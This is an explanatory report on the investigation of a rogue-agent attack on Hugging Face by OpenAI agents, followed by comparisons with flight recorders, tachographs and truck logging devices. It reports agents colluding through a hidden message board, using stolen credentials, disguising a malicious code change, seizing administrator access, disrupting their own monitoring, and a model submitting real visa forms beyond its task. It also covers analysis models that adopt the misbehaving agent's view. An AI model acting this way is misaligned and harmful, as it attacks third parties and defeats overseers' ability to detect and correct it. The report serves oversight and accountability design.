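Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The three researchers could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, and picked out passages for the researchers to read.

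The investigation required a lot of help from OpenAI. The model's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work until OpenAI removed them. OpenAI also raised the team's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and gave it free credits worth roughly $300 for each transcript, for an incident that lasted less than a week.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The team did not have time to make much use of the results of several searches.

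More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

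GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the team was relying on help from one of the models it was investigating. Ghanem and Al-Bander's warning about auditors that share components with the system under audit applies almost exactly. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Cotra said much the same in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

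Later evidence suggests which of the investigation's findings deserve the most trust. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on transcripts that people had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Catching every case meant accepting many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not yet suitable where missing a single case would be serious.

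By that standard, the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack is fairly reliable, because a few dozen errors would hardly change it. Findings about rare behaviour are weaker. When the team looked for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten examples, three to six of them genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. The team could read the examples and discard the false ones, but it had no comparable way to find cases the model had missed.

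Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company. A competitor's model would not share an origin with OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would have to send the competitor its agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on its own machines, if one were capable enough. A different model might also refuse the work, as two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, did when asked to label the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test.

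More time for human readers would also have helped. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. But they say that, in the time they had, an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible without AI.

### The critics and the investigators' reply

Critics welcomed the report but objected to the investigation's terms, above all its scope, which left out an intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Between 13 and 19 July, after losing access to Hugging Face, agents turned back to that network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI describes the intrusion in its own report and says it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. That is a fair reason to leave it out of an investigation of that attack, but it does not explain why METR and Redwood could not investigate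 it separately. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and says the company helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

The restriction on which questions the outside team could investigate mattered as much as the restriction on dates. On 27 June, within the agreed period, OpenAI's responders discovered from an alert that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. This may have been OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack. The public knows about the decision because OpenAI disclosed it, but the outside team could not examine it, since OpenAI's response was out of scope.

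Leaving out the later period also weakened the evidence about the earlier one. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

Another objection is to OpenAI's control over the text. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. As a safeguard, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement can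 warn readers of important omissions, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the agents' prompt out of its technical report. The outside team was allowed to ask about the prompt, and its report describes the instructions in general terms without reproducing them.

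The critics' broadest complaint is that the team needed OpenAI's goodwill to finish this investigation and to be invited to the next one. Wijk and colleagues largely concede this. They write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They also stress that OpenAI answered their questions openly, shared more data when asked and brought them in while its own investigation was still under way. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

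The investigators' admission describes a mild form of the pressure that leads to regulatory capture, though it comes from wanting future access rather than money. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but they do not say which judgement calls it affected, so readers cannot correct for it. It seems more likely to have softened the wording than to have changed the counts, which OpenAI partly replicated. Government accident investigators have less reason to worry about future access because they can demand evidence by law. In this case, though, the realistic alternative to the outside investigation was OpenAI's report alone.

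### Which jobs were independent

| Job | Who did it | Independent of OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | OpenAI's systems | No, although Hugging Face had its own records of the attack |
| Custody | OpenAI | No |
| Access | OpenAI decided what to share, and shared more when the team asked | No |
| Analysis | The team chose the methods and drew the conclusions; OpenAI's model did most of the reading | Partly |
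| Publication | The team wrote the report; OpenAI could redact it | Partly |
| Payment | METR took no fee; OpenAI provided about $400,000 of model use | Partly |

Because OpenAI kept the records, the researchers could not check everything they wrote. They kept editing their report after each visit, when they could no longer open the transcripts. After leaving OpenAI, they added an account of other agents pressing one agent to sacrifice its own chances of success in an experiment that might help the group. The agent's reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the researchers could not confirm what it did next. A second team that doubted their conclusions would also have to ask OpenAI for the evidence.

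Giving the investigators their own copy would have solved this, but the transcripts contained working attack techniques and may have contained stolen credentials. It would be safer for OpenAI to preserve the exact set of records the investigators used and commit in advance to letting others re-examine it.

More independent access would have been easier to arrange. The nearly complete set came from a search for a single string of text, the message board's address. The search required no access to the model and no control over OpenAI's systems. The team asked for broader data on 3 August and received them on 15 August, after its own sample had shown how much was missing.

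## How flight recorders are kept and read

Airlines own and pay for the flight recorders on their aircraft, but after a crash a state investigator takes the recorders and controls who reads them. METR and Redwood Research had no such power at OpenAI, which kept the transcripts and chose what to share. People who want AI companies to lose that control often cite aviation as a model, but state investigators do not control all of aviation's safety information. Airlines keep the data from routine flights, and American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, the space agency.

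### What the recorders store

A large airliner carries two recorders, usually in the tail. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading from at least the last 25 hours of operation. The cockpit voice recorder has four audio channels, three for the crew's microphones and one for a microphone that picks up the whole cockpit. The fourth channel also records background noise, alarms and clicks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, can often use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a failure happened, according to its *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*.

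Regulators require the recorders and set the minimum list of measurements, and aircraft manufacturers install the equipment. The minimum is 88, but a new Boeing 737-800 records over 1,500 and an Airbus A380 more than 2,800, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). Most measurements are numbers or switch positions with a known normal range, so software can search a whole flight for anything unusual.

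A recorder has to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and 30 days at the pressure found 20,000 feet under the sea. A beacon helps searchers find it in water. After a UPS freighter crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, the NTSB opened a badly charred voice recorder and recovered the sound of a bell that had rung for the last 25 seconds, Tom's Hardware reported. If the memory unit is badly damaged, technicians may have to read each chip separately and reassemble the data. They need information and software from the recorder's manufacturer to do this, so investigators depend on the manufacturer even when they have full legal custody of the recorder.

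### From the wreckage to the final report

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for crash investigations. Under its *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the country where the accident happened takes custody of the wreckage and opens an investigation. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Any proceedings by courts or regulators to assign blame must be separate.

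The investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the recorders and must arrange for a laboratory to read them without delay. Many countries have no suitable laboratory and use another country's. Custody is more complicated when a crime is involved. According to the National Park Service, the FBI took charge of the voice recorder from United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers crashed on 11 September 2001, and flew it to the NTSB and then to a Honeywell facility.

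Companies take part as advisers. The countries where the airline and the aircraft's designer and manufacturer are based can each appoint a representative, who can bring experts proposed by those companies. The experts may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the recorders and argue about causes in meetings. They work under supervision, must hand over all relevant information, and may not reveal findings without permission. In the United States, the committee that listens to a voice recording usually includes the NTSB, the regulator, the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union.

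This arrangement answers the objection that outsiders lack context. A Boeing engineer can explain that a strange reading is normal for that model, and the union and the airline can dispute that. The engineer's employer may face lawsuits over the crash, so the engineer has a stake in the explanation, but no company hears the recording alone. Wijk and colleagues also got explanations from OpenAI's staff, but they depended on OpenAI for access, whereas Annex 13 puts the investigator in charge of the company's experts.

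The company also has less power over the report's text. The investigator sends a draft to the countries involved, which usually have 30 days to comment. The airline and manufacturer can comment through their governments. The investigator must amend the report to reflect a country's comments or, if that country wishes, attach them. Nobody outside the investigation has a right to delete passages, as OpenAI did.

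Annex 13 calls for a public final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) quotes an airline association's safety director, who says investigators publish final reports for only about half the accidents they investigate under these rules. China has not published a final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. The usual explanation for missing reports is a shortage of expert staff, though some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the aircraft down deliberately. Even when investigators are independent of the airline, they can depend on a government that does not want to publish their findings.

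### Limits on releasing cockpit recordings

The public almost never hears a cockpit recording. The US Congress forbids the NTSB to release any of the audio, so the board publishes a written transcript of the relevant parts. It does this at a public hearing or, if there is none, when it releases most of its factual reports on the accident.

Annex 13 also keeps the audio from the public and restricts its other uses. A court that wants a recording must first show that it cannot establish an important fact without the recording. A designated authority then weighs the benefit of disclosure against the likely harm to future investigations. The factors it considers include whether the recording can be anonymised and whether it points to gross negligence or a crime.

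Pilots' unions have fought for these limits because cockpit microphones record their members at work. The argument resurfaced when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, proposed extending voice recordings from two hours to 25. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) summarises the objections. The Teamsters union feared that crews would stop talking openly if they worried about how an employer might interpret their words. That would be dangerous, because pilots catch each other's mistakes by speaking up. Another union, the Independent Pilots Association, said some countries already use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. Individual commenters objected that a longer recording would expose unrelated conversations from flights before the accident.

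The FAA replied that its rules already forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, and that nobody had reported it misusing them. But those rules bind only the FAA. Once investigators return a recorder, the FAA has no authority over what the airline does with the recording, and it told the unions to take that concern to the airlines. ICAO suggests that investigators encrypt or overwrite the audio before returning the recorder.

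### Routine flight data and reports to NASA

Most flights end safely, and no investigator ever sees their data. Under a voluntary US programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines copy the measurements from ordinary flights and search them for hard landings, steep approaches and other warning signs. The airline holds the data and gives the FAA aggregate figures. In return, a 2001 rule bars the FAA from using the data to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule does not bind employers, so airlines and unions commonly agree that only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, may link a flight to its crew.

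FOQA works without an outside body holding the data partly because an airline has its own reasons to find a pattern of hard landings, which damage aircraft and can lead to crashes. But the regulator sees only totals and has to trust the airline's account of the individual flights.

NASA's role began with a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots about the problem, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

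The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People in aviation have submitted more than two million reports. These help identify hazards but don't reliably show how common they are, because people report only what they notice and choose to admit.

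The FAA pays for NASA's reporting system, but this has not ruined it, because pilots cared about who held the reports and the FAA never learns who wrote them. In all three arrangements, the record goes to someone with little reason to misuse it. Airlines may be at fault in an accident, so they do not control the evidence. The FAA does not hold routine flight data or pilots' reports of their own mistakes, since pilots fear punishment. AI agents raise the same question of whom people have reason to distrust, and the answer may differ between an incident investigation, everyday monitoring and an engineer's report of a near miss.

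### Two recordings that ended too soon

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound, continued running on the ground and recorded over the emergency before anyone switched it off. The data recorder was intact, and investigators used it to narrow the search for the missing panel, according to Airways.

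A violent crash usually cuts the recorder's power, which preserves the last two hours of audio. After a less serious incident, the crew has to remember to switch the recorder off, or it will record over that audio. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which relevant audio was overwritten, and the same problem hampered its work on at least 14 more over the next few years. In one of the first 14, in 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where other airliners were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the incident was, the audio had been overwritten.

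After the Alaska Airlines incident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called for 25-hour recorders on every airliner, old and new. The NTSB had recommended them for new aircraft in 2018, and Europe has required them on large new aircraft since 2021. Congress mandated them in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule in February 2026. US airliners built since 16 May 2025 must have the longer recorders, and existing ones must have them by 16 May 2030. Later dates apply to some smaller new aircraft.

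The FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, so cost does not explain the delay for new aircraft. Replacing recorders across the existing fleet would cost roughly $580 million for equipment alone.

A longer recording would not have explained the Alaska Airlines blowout, though. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for repairs and closed it without the bolts that held it in place. The most important missing record was of that work, done months before the flight, which Boeing had not documented. For an AI agent, the equivalent record would be the history of its training, which OpenAI did not give METR's team.

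On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, struck birds near Muan airport in South Korea, landed without its wheels down and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier, so there is no recording of the crew's final decisions, and more memory would not have helped. Some newer voice recorders have a battery that keeps them running if the aircraft loses electrical power, but this aircraft, built in 2009, did not have one.

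Investigators still had the wreckage, radio calls and video of the landing. Their independence was also a problem, because the investigating board belonged to the transport ministry, which was responsible for airports. Bereaved families questioned whether the board could judge the ministry's decisions.

A company can delete an AI agent's transcript before anyone knows it matters, or the recording can stop during the run, as it did for some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Keeping transcripts longer fixes only the first problem, and fixing the second requires recording software that does not depend on the agent's own computer.

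### An accident investigator for AI

The Hugging Face attack led to several calls for something like the NTSB for AI. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's request for an independent government investigation with help from outside auditors. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, proposed a permanent federal agency that could compel companies to produce documents and testimony.

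That power is the best argument for an AI investigator. US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its incident logs, then complained that its 31 August reply did not include them. His letter gave him no more right to the transcripts than METR had. An investigator with legal powers could also examine what METR's agreement excluded, such as how OpenAI's staff responded when they first found the agents' message board.

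An air crash is usually obvious within minutes, but an AI agent's failure can go unnoticed because it looks like ordinary internet traffic. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice its agents' hacking for a week. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October.

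Outsiders detected the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks, so a commentary in Fortune (2026) slightly overstated its case when it argued that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. But nobody has the job of looking for such incidents. An agency that only investigates accidents would not fill this gap, because it would depend on companies' monitoring, victims and luck to learn of them.

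In aviation, if the country where an incident took place is unaware of it, the country where the aircraft is registered or the airline is based must report it without waiting for complete information. OpenAI said its warning about the Medicare breach was late because it wanted to send a full account. A similar rule for AI would have ruled out that excuse, but OpenAI would still have taken weeks to find the breach.

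Companies should keep records of their AI agents for longer than they typically take to discover an incident, which for now means many months. Twenty-five hours of flight recordings is enough for most aircraft incidents because somebody usually notices within a day. OpenAI took months to find some of its incidents, and if it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, little would have been left to investigate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve.

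An agent's record would also be harder to read than a flight recorder's. An agent's transcript resembles a cockpit voice recording more than flight data, because it is open-ended language and may include other people's private messages. A committee can listen to all two hours of cockpit audio, but METR's team could not read all of the Hugging Face transcripts and left most of the reading to an AI model.

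Developers could make part of the record more like flight data by logging a fixed list of events, such as log-ins, payments, deleted files and connections to outside servers. An investigator could search these quickly for actions an agent had no permission to take, but would still need the transcript to assess whether the agent recognised that it lacked permission. Transcripts could be handled like cockpit audio, with investigators seeing everything and the public seeing only the passages that investigators judge pertinent.

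An agency would also have to choose its cases, since agents misbehave far more often than airliners crash. Under ICAO's test, an event is a "serious incident" if it could credibly have become an accident and there were few or no defences left to prevent it. The country where it happened must then investigate, except in the case of very light aircraft. The message board that OpenAI found on 27 June, ten days before the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, might well have met that standard. That is easier to see in hindsight, but investigating near misses can do the most good, because nobody has yet been harmed.

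*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and GovAI wants reporting them to be mandatory. GovAI also proposes testing "safe harbours" to protect developers that report candidly and early. NASA's system is an encouraging precedent, but it protects individual pilots who make honest mistakes. A company that removes safeguards to save money and then reports the result has a weaker claim to leniency. Protecting the engineers who report problems, including from their employers, would be closer to what NASA does.

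Who receives the reports matters too. Hoefer reports that the White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and has asked Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to design the process. The department also uses AI. Annex 13 keeps investigators separate from the authorities that run and regulate aviation. Companies and the public would have more reason to trust an AI investigator with the same separation.

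Even a good investigator may be unable to make anyone act on its findings. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA. It judged the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One recommendation was to require a system that could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a recommendation from another has 90 days to report what it will do or explain why it will do nothing. For AI, GovAI proposes going further by requiring developers to plan fixes and having someone check that they make them.

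## Tachographs and electronic logs in trucks

Unlike pilots, who have little to gain from a broken flight recorder, truck drivers often have a reason to falsify their records of working hours, because the law limits how long they may drive and many are paid by the mile. The US government has limited interstate truckers' hours since 1937. According to *'Data Driven' Review*, which discusses Karen Levy's book on the monitoring of truckers, drivers, employers and customers have dodged the limits for just as long when the rules got in the way of making money.

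The European Union and the United States both require most trucks to record driving time electronically, and in both places the trucking company owns the recorder. In the EU, public authorities approve the design and license the workshops that install it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own products, and the regulator has since removed many of them from its list.

### How a tachograph resists cheating

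A tachograph records a truck's speed, the distance it travels, and whether the driver is driving, resting or doing other work. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) sets the European Union's rules for tachographs. The device's main parts are a motion sensor, usually on the gearbox, and a vehicle unit in the cab. The vehicle unit contains a clock, a memory, a printer and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver.

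The sensor sends a pulse as the wheels turn and also keeps its own count. The vehicle unit requests that count in encrypted form and compares it with the pulses it received. A workshop has to pair the two parts using a special card, so a driver can't simply plug in a different sensor. Seals cover the connection to the gearbox and other places where someone could tamper with the equipment.

Four kinds of smart card control access to the tachograph. A driver card identifies one driver and stores their activity. A company card lets a trucking company read and download its own data. A workshop card lets technicians calibrate the device, and a control card gives inspectors access to the records. National authorities issue all four and keep linked registers of driver cards, so that a driver cannot get a second card in another country and split a long day between the two.

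Each card and vehicle unit has a cryptographic key and a certificate for that key from a national authority. The national authorities get their own certificates from a root authority run by the European Commission. When someone inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit check each other's certificates. The vehicle unit also signs the data it exports, so an inspector can tell if somebody has edited the file.

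If someone interferes with the sensor, though, the vehicle unit will put a valid signature on a false record. Newer "smart" tachographs therefore compare the sensor's signal with satellite positions and record a "vehicle motion conflict" if the two disagree. METR's team used the same principle when it compared OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' message board.

### Who can read the record

| Reader | What they can see | Time limits |
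|---|---|---|
| Driver | Own activity, plus copies of downloaded card data on request | Must be able to show inspectors the current day and the previous 56 |
| Trucking company | Data from its own use of the truck, and its drivers' card data | Must keep downloads for at least a year |
| Inspector with a control card | Data in the vehicle unit and on driver cards | The vehicle unit holds about a year |
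| Approved workshop | Data it needs to test and calibrate the device | Its card lasts at most one year |
| Officer using a roadside radio | A short list of warning signs, with the truck's speed and registration number | Must delete the data within three hours unless they suggest tampering |
| Outside software | Data from the tachograph's interface | Needs the driver's verifiable consent for personal data |

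The radio query lets officers check a truck without stopping it. Their equipment requests data from the passing truck's tachograph on problems such as a recent security breach, a long power cut, a sensor fault or driving without a card. The reply doesn't include the driver's name or a log of the day. Officers can use the reply to decide which truck to pull over, but it can't lead to an automatic fine. If a roadside check doesn't confirm the suspicion, they must delete the data.

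A public body could run a similar query on the software that records a deployer's AI agents, checking whether it had stopped, lost data or changed its settings, without seeing any transcripts. This would have been relevant to the two OpenAI agents that disrupted their own monitoring in October 2026. An outsider could use the results to decide where to look, but not to learn what an agent had done. Users would lose much less privacy than if the outsider received a continuous copy of everything.

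The EU also limits how closely a tachograph can track a driver. It stores the truck's position at the start and end of the working day, at border crossings, when loading or unloading, and after every three hours of driving. If a driver makes one pickup and one delivery and drives for eight hours without crossing a border, it would store at most six positions. The device may temporarily use other positions to check the motion sensor, but nobody can read them and it must delete them afterwards. Authorities may use personal data only to enforce specified road transport laws.

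Drivers must consent before outside software gets their data, but this protection is weaker than it looks because a driver may find it hard to refuse an employer who wants to connect a fleet management system.

The EU has expanded both what tachographs record and which vehicles need them. New trucks have had to record border crossings and loading stops since August 2023, and older trucks that work outside their home country had to get the newer device by August 2025. Since July 2026, the rules have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods internationally. Before that, vans could do much of the same work as trucks without a tachograph, which gave companies a reason to use them instead.

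### The workshops that keep the recorder honest

An approved workshop must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. The workshop checks the seals, looks for devices that alter the signal and measures the tyres. The tachograph calculates distance by counting wheel turns, so it records wrong speeds and distances if the tyre size in its settings is wrong.

This gives the workshops a great deal of power, because a corrupt technician with a valid card could make a rigged tachograph look properly calibrated. National authorities therefore audit every workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits on at least 10% of workshops annually. If they picked that 10% at random, a workshop would have a 59% chance of going five years without an unannounced audit. The regulation also requires governments to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops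 and trucking companies, but the truck owner is normally the workshop's customer, a conflict that also affects auditors in other industries.

A tachograph has to pass three examinations before a manufacturer can sell it. A certification body that the Commission recognises examines its security, a national authority tests its functions, and a single laboratory under the Commission's authority tests whether it works with other manufacturers' equipment. A manufacturer can't apply in several countries to find the most lenient one, and it must notify the national authority before changing the hardware or software.

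To certify a tachograph, the security body has to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge cannot exploit its known weaknesses. This is a modest standard, and a well-funded attacker might find a new weakness. But someone who defeats the sensor still has to get past the satellite comparison, the seals and the next inspection.

It is hard to measure how often drivers and companies succeed in tampering. Inspectors prefer to stop trucks that already look suspicious, so the share of stopped trucks with altered tachographs probably overstates the share on the road. But inspectors undercount the total, because they stop only a small fraction of trucks and miss the best-hidden devices. Detected tampering may rise because there is more cheating or just because inspectors have better equipment. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, as OpenAI's list of 19 showed.

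### American devices that vouch for themselves

The American equivalent of the tachograph is the electronic logging device, or ELD, which connects to the truck's engine. Most commercial drivers have had to use one since December 2017. Drivers of trucks with a model year before 2000 are exempt, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) confirms that they will remain exempt.

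The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, keeps a public list of registered electronic logging devices (ELDs). Suppliers have been able to certify their own products since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. As a result, suppliers "put themselves on the list", said Justin Sanders, a safety consultant who audits drivers' logs, in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025).

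On 12 November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 devices from its list of certified electronic logging devices (ELDs), the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the agency's allegations. Some providers ran a support line that trucking companies could call to erase driving time and insert fake rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, because the provider had shortened the driving time but not the distance. A truck that averaged 65 miles per hour would appear to have averaged 130 if someone deleted half its driving hours.

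Drivers can also invent a co-driver and assign some of their hours to that person. The EU's system makes this harder because a second driver needs a card from a public authority. A driver can still borrow a card, but only from a real colleague who is willing to give up some legal driving time.

The American providers are separate from the trucking firms whose hours they record, but this third-party monitoring still failed. A provider that helps its customers cheat can win business from one that doesn't. Companies that sell logging tools for AI agents also depend on the firms whose agents they record, so hiring one adds little independence unless somebody else checks what the tool records and who can edit it.

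FMCSA had already tightened its procedures in December 2025. The new steps include verifying an applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, then comparing the application with active, revoked and pending ones (CDLLife, 2025). This should make it harder for a revoked provider to return under a new name. However, Lockridge (2025), in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, notes that manufacturers still certify their own devices. Checking an application also cannot show whether a provider's support staff will delete driving time from a log.

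Revoking devices that trucks already use hurts honest customers, many of whom had presumably trusted the government's list of registered devices. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) reports that trucking companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors may order their drivers off the road. After an earlier round of revocations, CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) described drivers returning to the paper logs that the devices had replaced.

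Revocation may also fail to remove the underlying fault. *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same few software platforms. If a platform lets someone falsify logs, revoking one device leaves the others that use it on sale. AI agents with different names can likewise share a model or a logging tool, so a certifier would need to know what each product is built on.

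The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade group, now wants independent certification like Canada's. Its members compete with companies that cheat, so it has a commercial reason to support stricter checks, but its proposal addresses the obvious weakness. Lockridge (2026), in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, says that three of ATA's six recommendations could take effect fairly quickly without new regulations. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) reports that ATA also wants certification reviews to continue after approval. Those reviews are needed because a provider could pass every test with an accurate device and start helping customers cheat through its support line the following week. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA's Barrs*, reported in October that FMCSA has been considering its own changes to how it oversees the devices.

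### Certifying a recorder for agents

The EU's experience suggests that an AI company could own its recording software and still produce records that outsiders have reason to trust. A public body would have to certify that the software captures every tool call, that the agent cannot interfere with it and that staff cannot edit the record unnoticed. The certifier could test this by running an agent through a scripted series of actions, including failed and forbidden ones, and comparing the log with the script, much as a workshop tests a tachograph over a known distance.

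The certifier only needs to approve the recorder. Waiting for approval of every agent update would be impractical, because developers update their agents far more often than truck makers redesign a gearbox. If a company keeps its recording software separate from the rest of the agent, it can replace the model without applying for approval again, as long as the new model cannot access the recorder and doesn't act in ways the recorder doesn't capture.

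Certification would not give outside monitors access to the records. EU inspectors can demand a trucking company's downloads, which the company must hand over. If METR had worked with a certified recorder at OpenAI but without the power to demand records, it would have known that its 285 transcripts were authentic, but it would still have had to ask for the other thousand.

### Harassment, searches and the driver's employer

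A device that stops a company from overworking its drivers can also help the company pressure them. A dispatcher who sees that a resting driver has two legal hours left can call and tell the driver to use them. Congress had required the FMCSA to consider how to prevent such harassment, and in 2011 a US federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, struck down an earlier FMCSA rule on electronic logs because the agency had not properly done so.

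Congress then made the devices compulsory in a 2012 law. *3 Ways ELDs Should Help Prevent Driver Coercion* (Cullen, 2017) quotes an executive at a company that sells them, who says worries about drivers led FMCSA to include protections against harassment. These fairly narrow protections apply when a company uses information from the device to make a driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or tired. A call that wakes a driver who can legally continue may be unpleasant but still allowed.

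An association of independent drivers challenged the new rule, arguing that its provisions against harassment were too weak and that mandatory electronic recording was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. The Seventh Circuit rejected both arguments in 2016. It held that even if the recording was a search, it was reasonable, because trucking is a heavily regulated industry and the government has a strong interest in preventing tired driving. That reasoning would not transfer easily to AI agents, because many of them handle the correspondence of private people who have never worked in a regulated industry.

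The court considered what the government required, but employers can collect much more. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to a law that everyone must carry a phone. In practice, such a law would also require people to carry a camera, internet access and location tracking, because almost all phones now include them. Logging devices likewise come bundled with other ways of watching drivers, and the additional surveillance costs companies less once they have had to buy the device. A law that requires AI companies to keep agent transcripts could have the same effect on employees who work through agents, because their managers would gain a detailed record of the working day.

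In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says many drivers also find it hard to accept the device's suggestion that they can't be trusted to tell the truth. Many told Levy that the industry's real problems were low pay and detention, the hours they spend waiting for warehouses to load or unload their trucks. A driver who has lost three hours at a warehouse has a stronger motive to falsify the log. The device records the driver's violation, but the warehouse that caused the delay faces no penalty.

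### Whether better records made the roads safer

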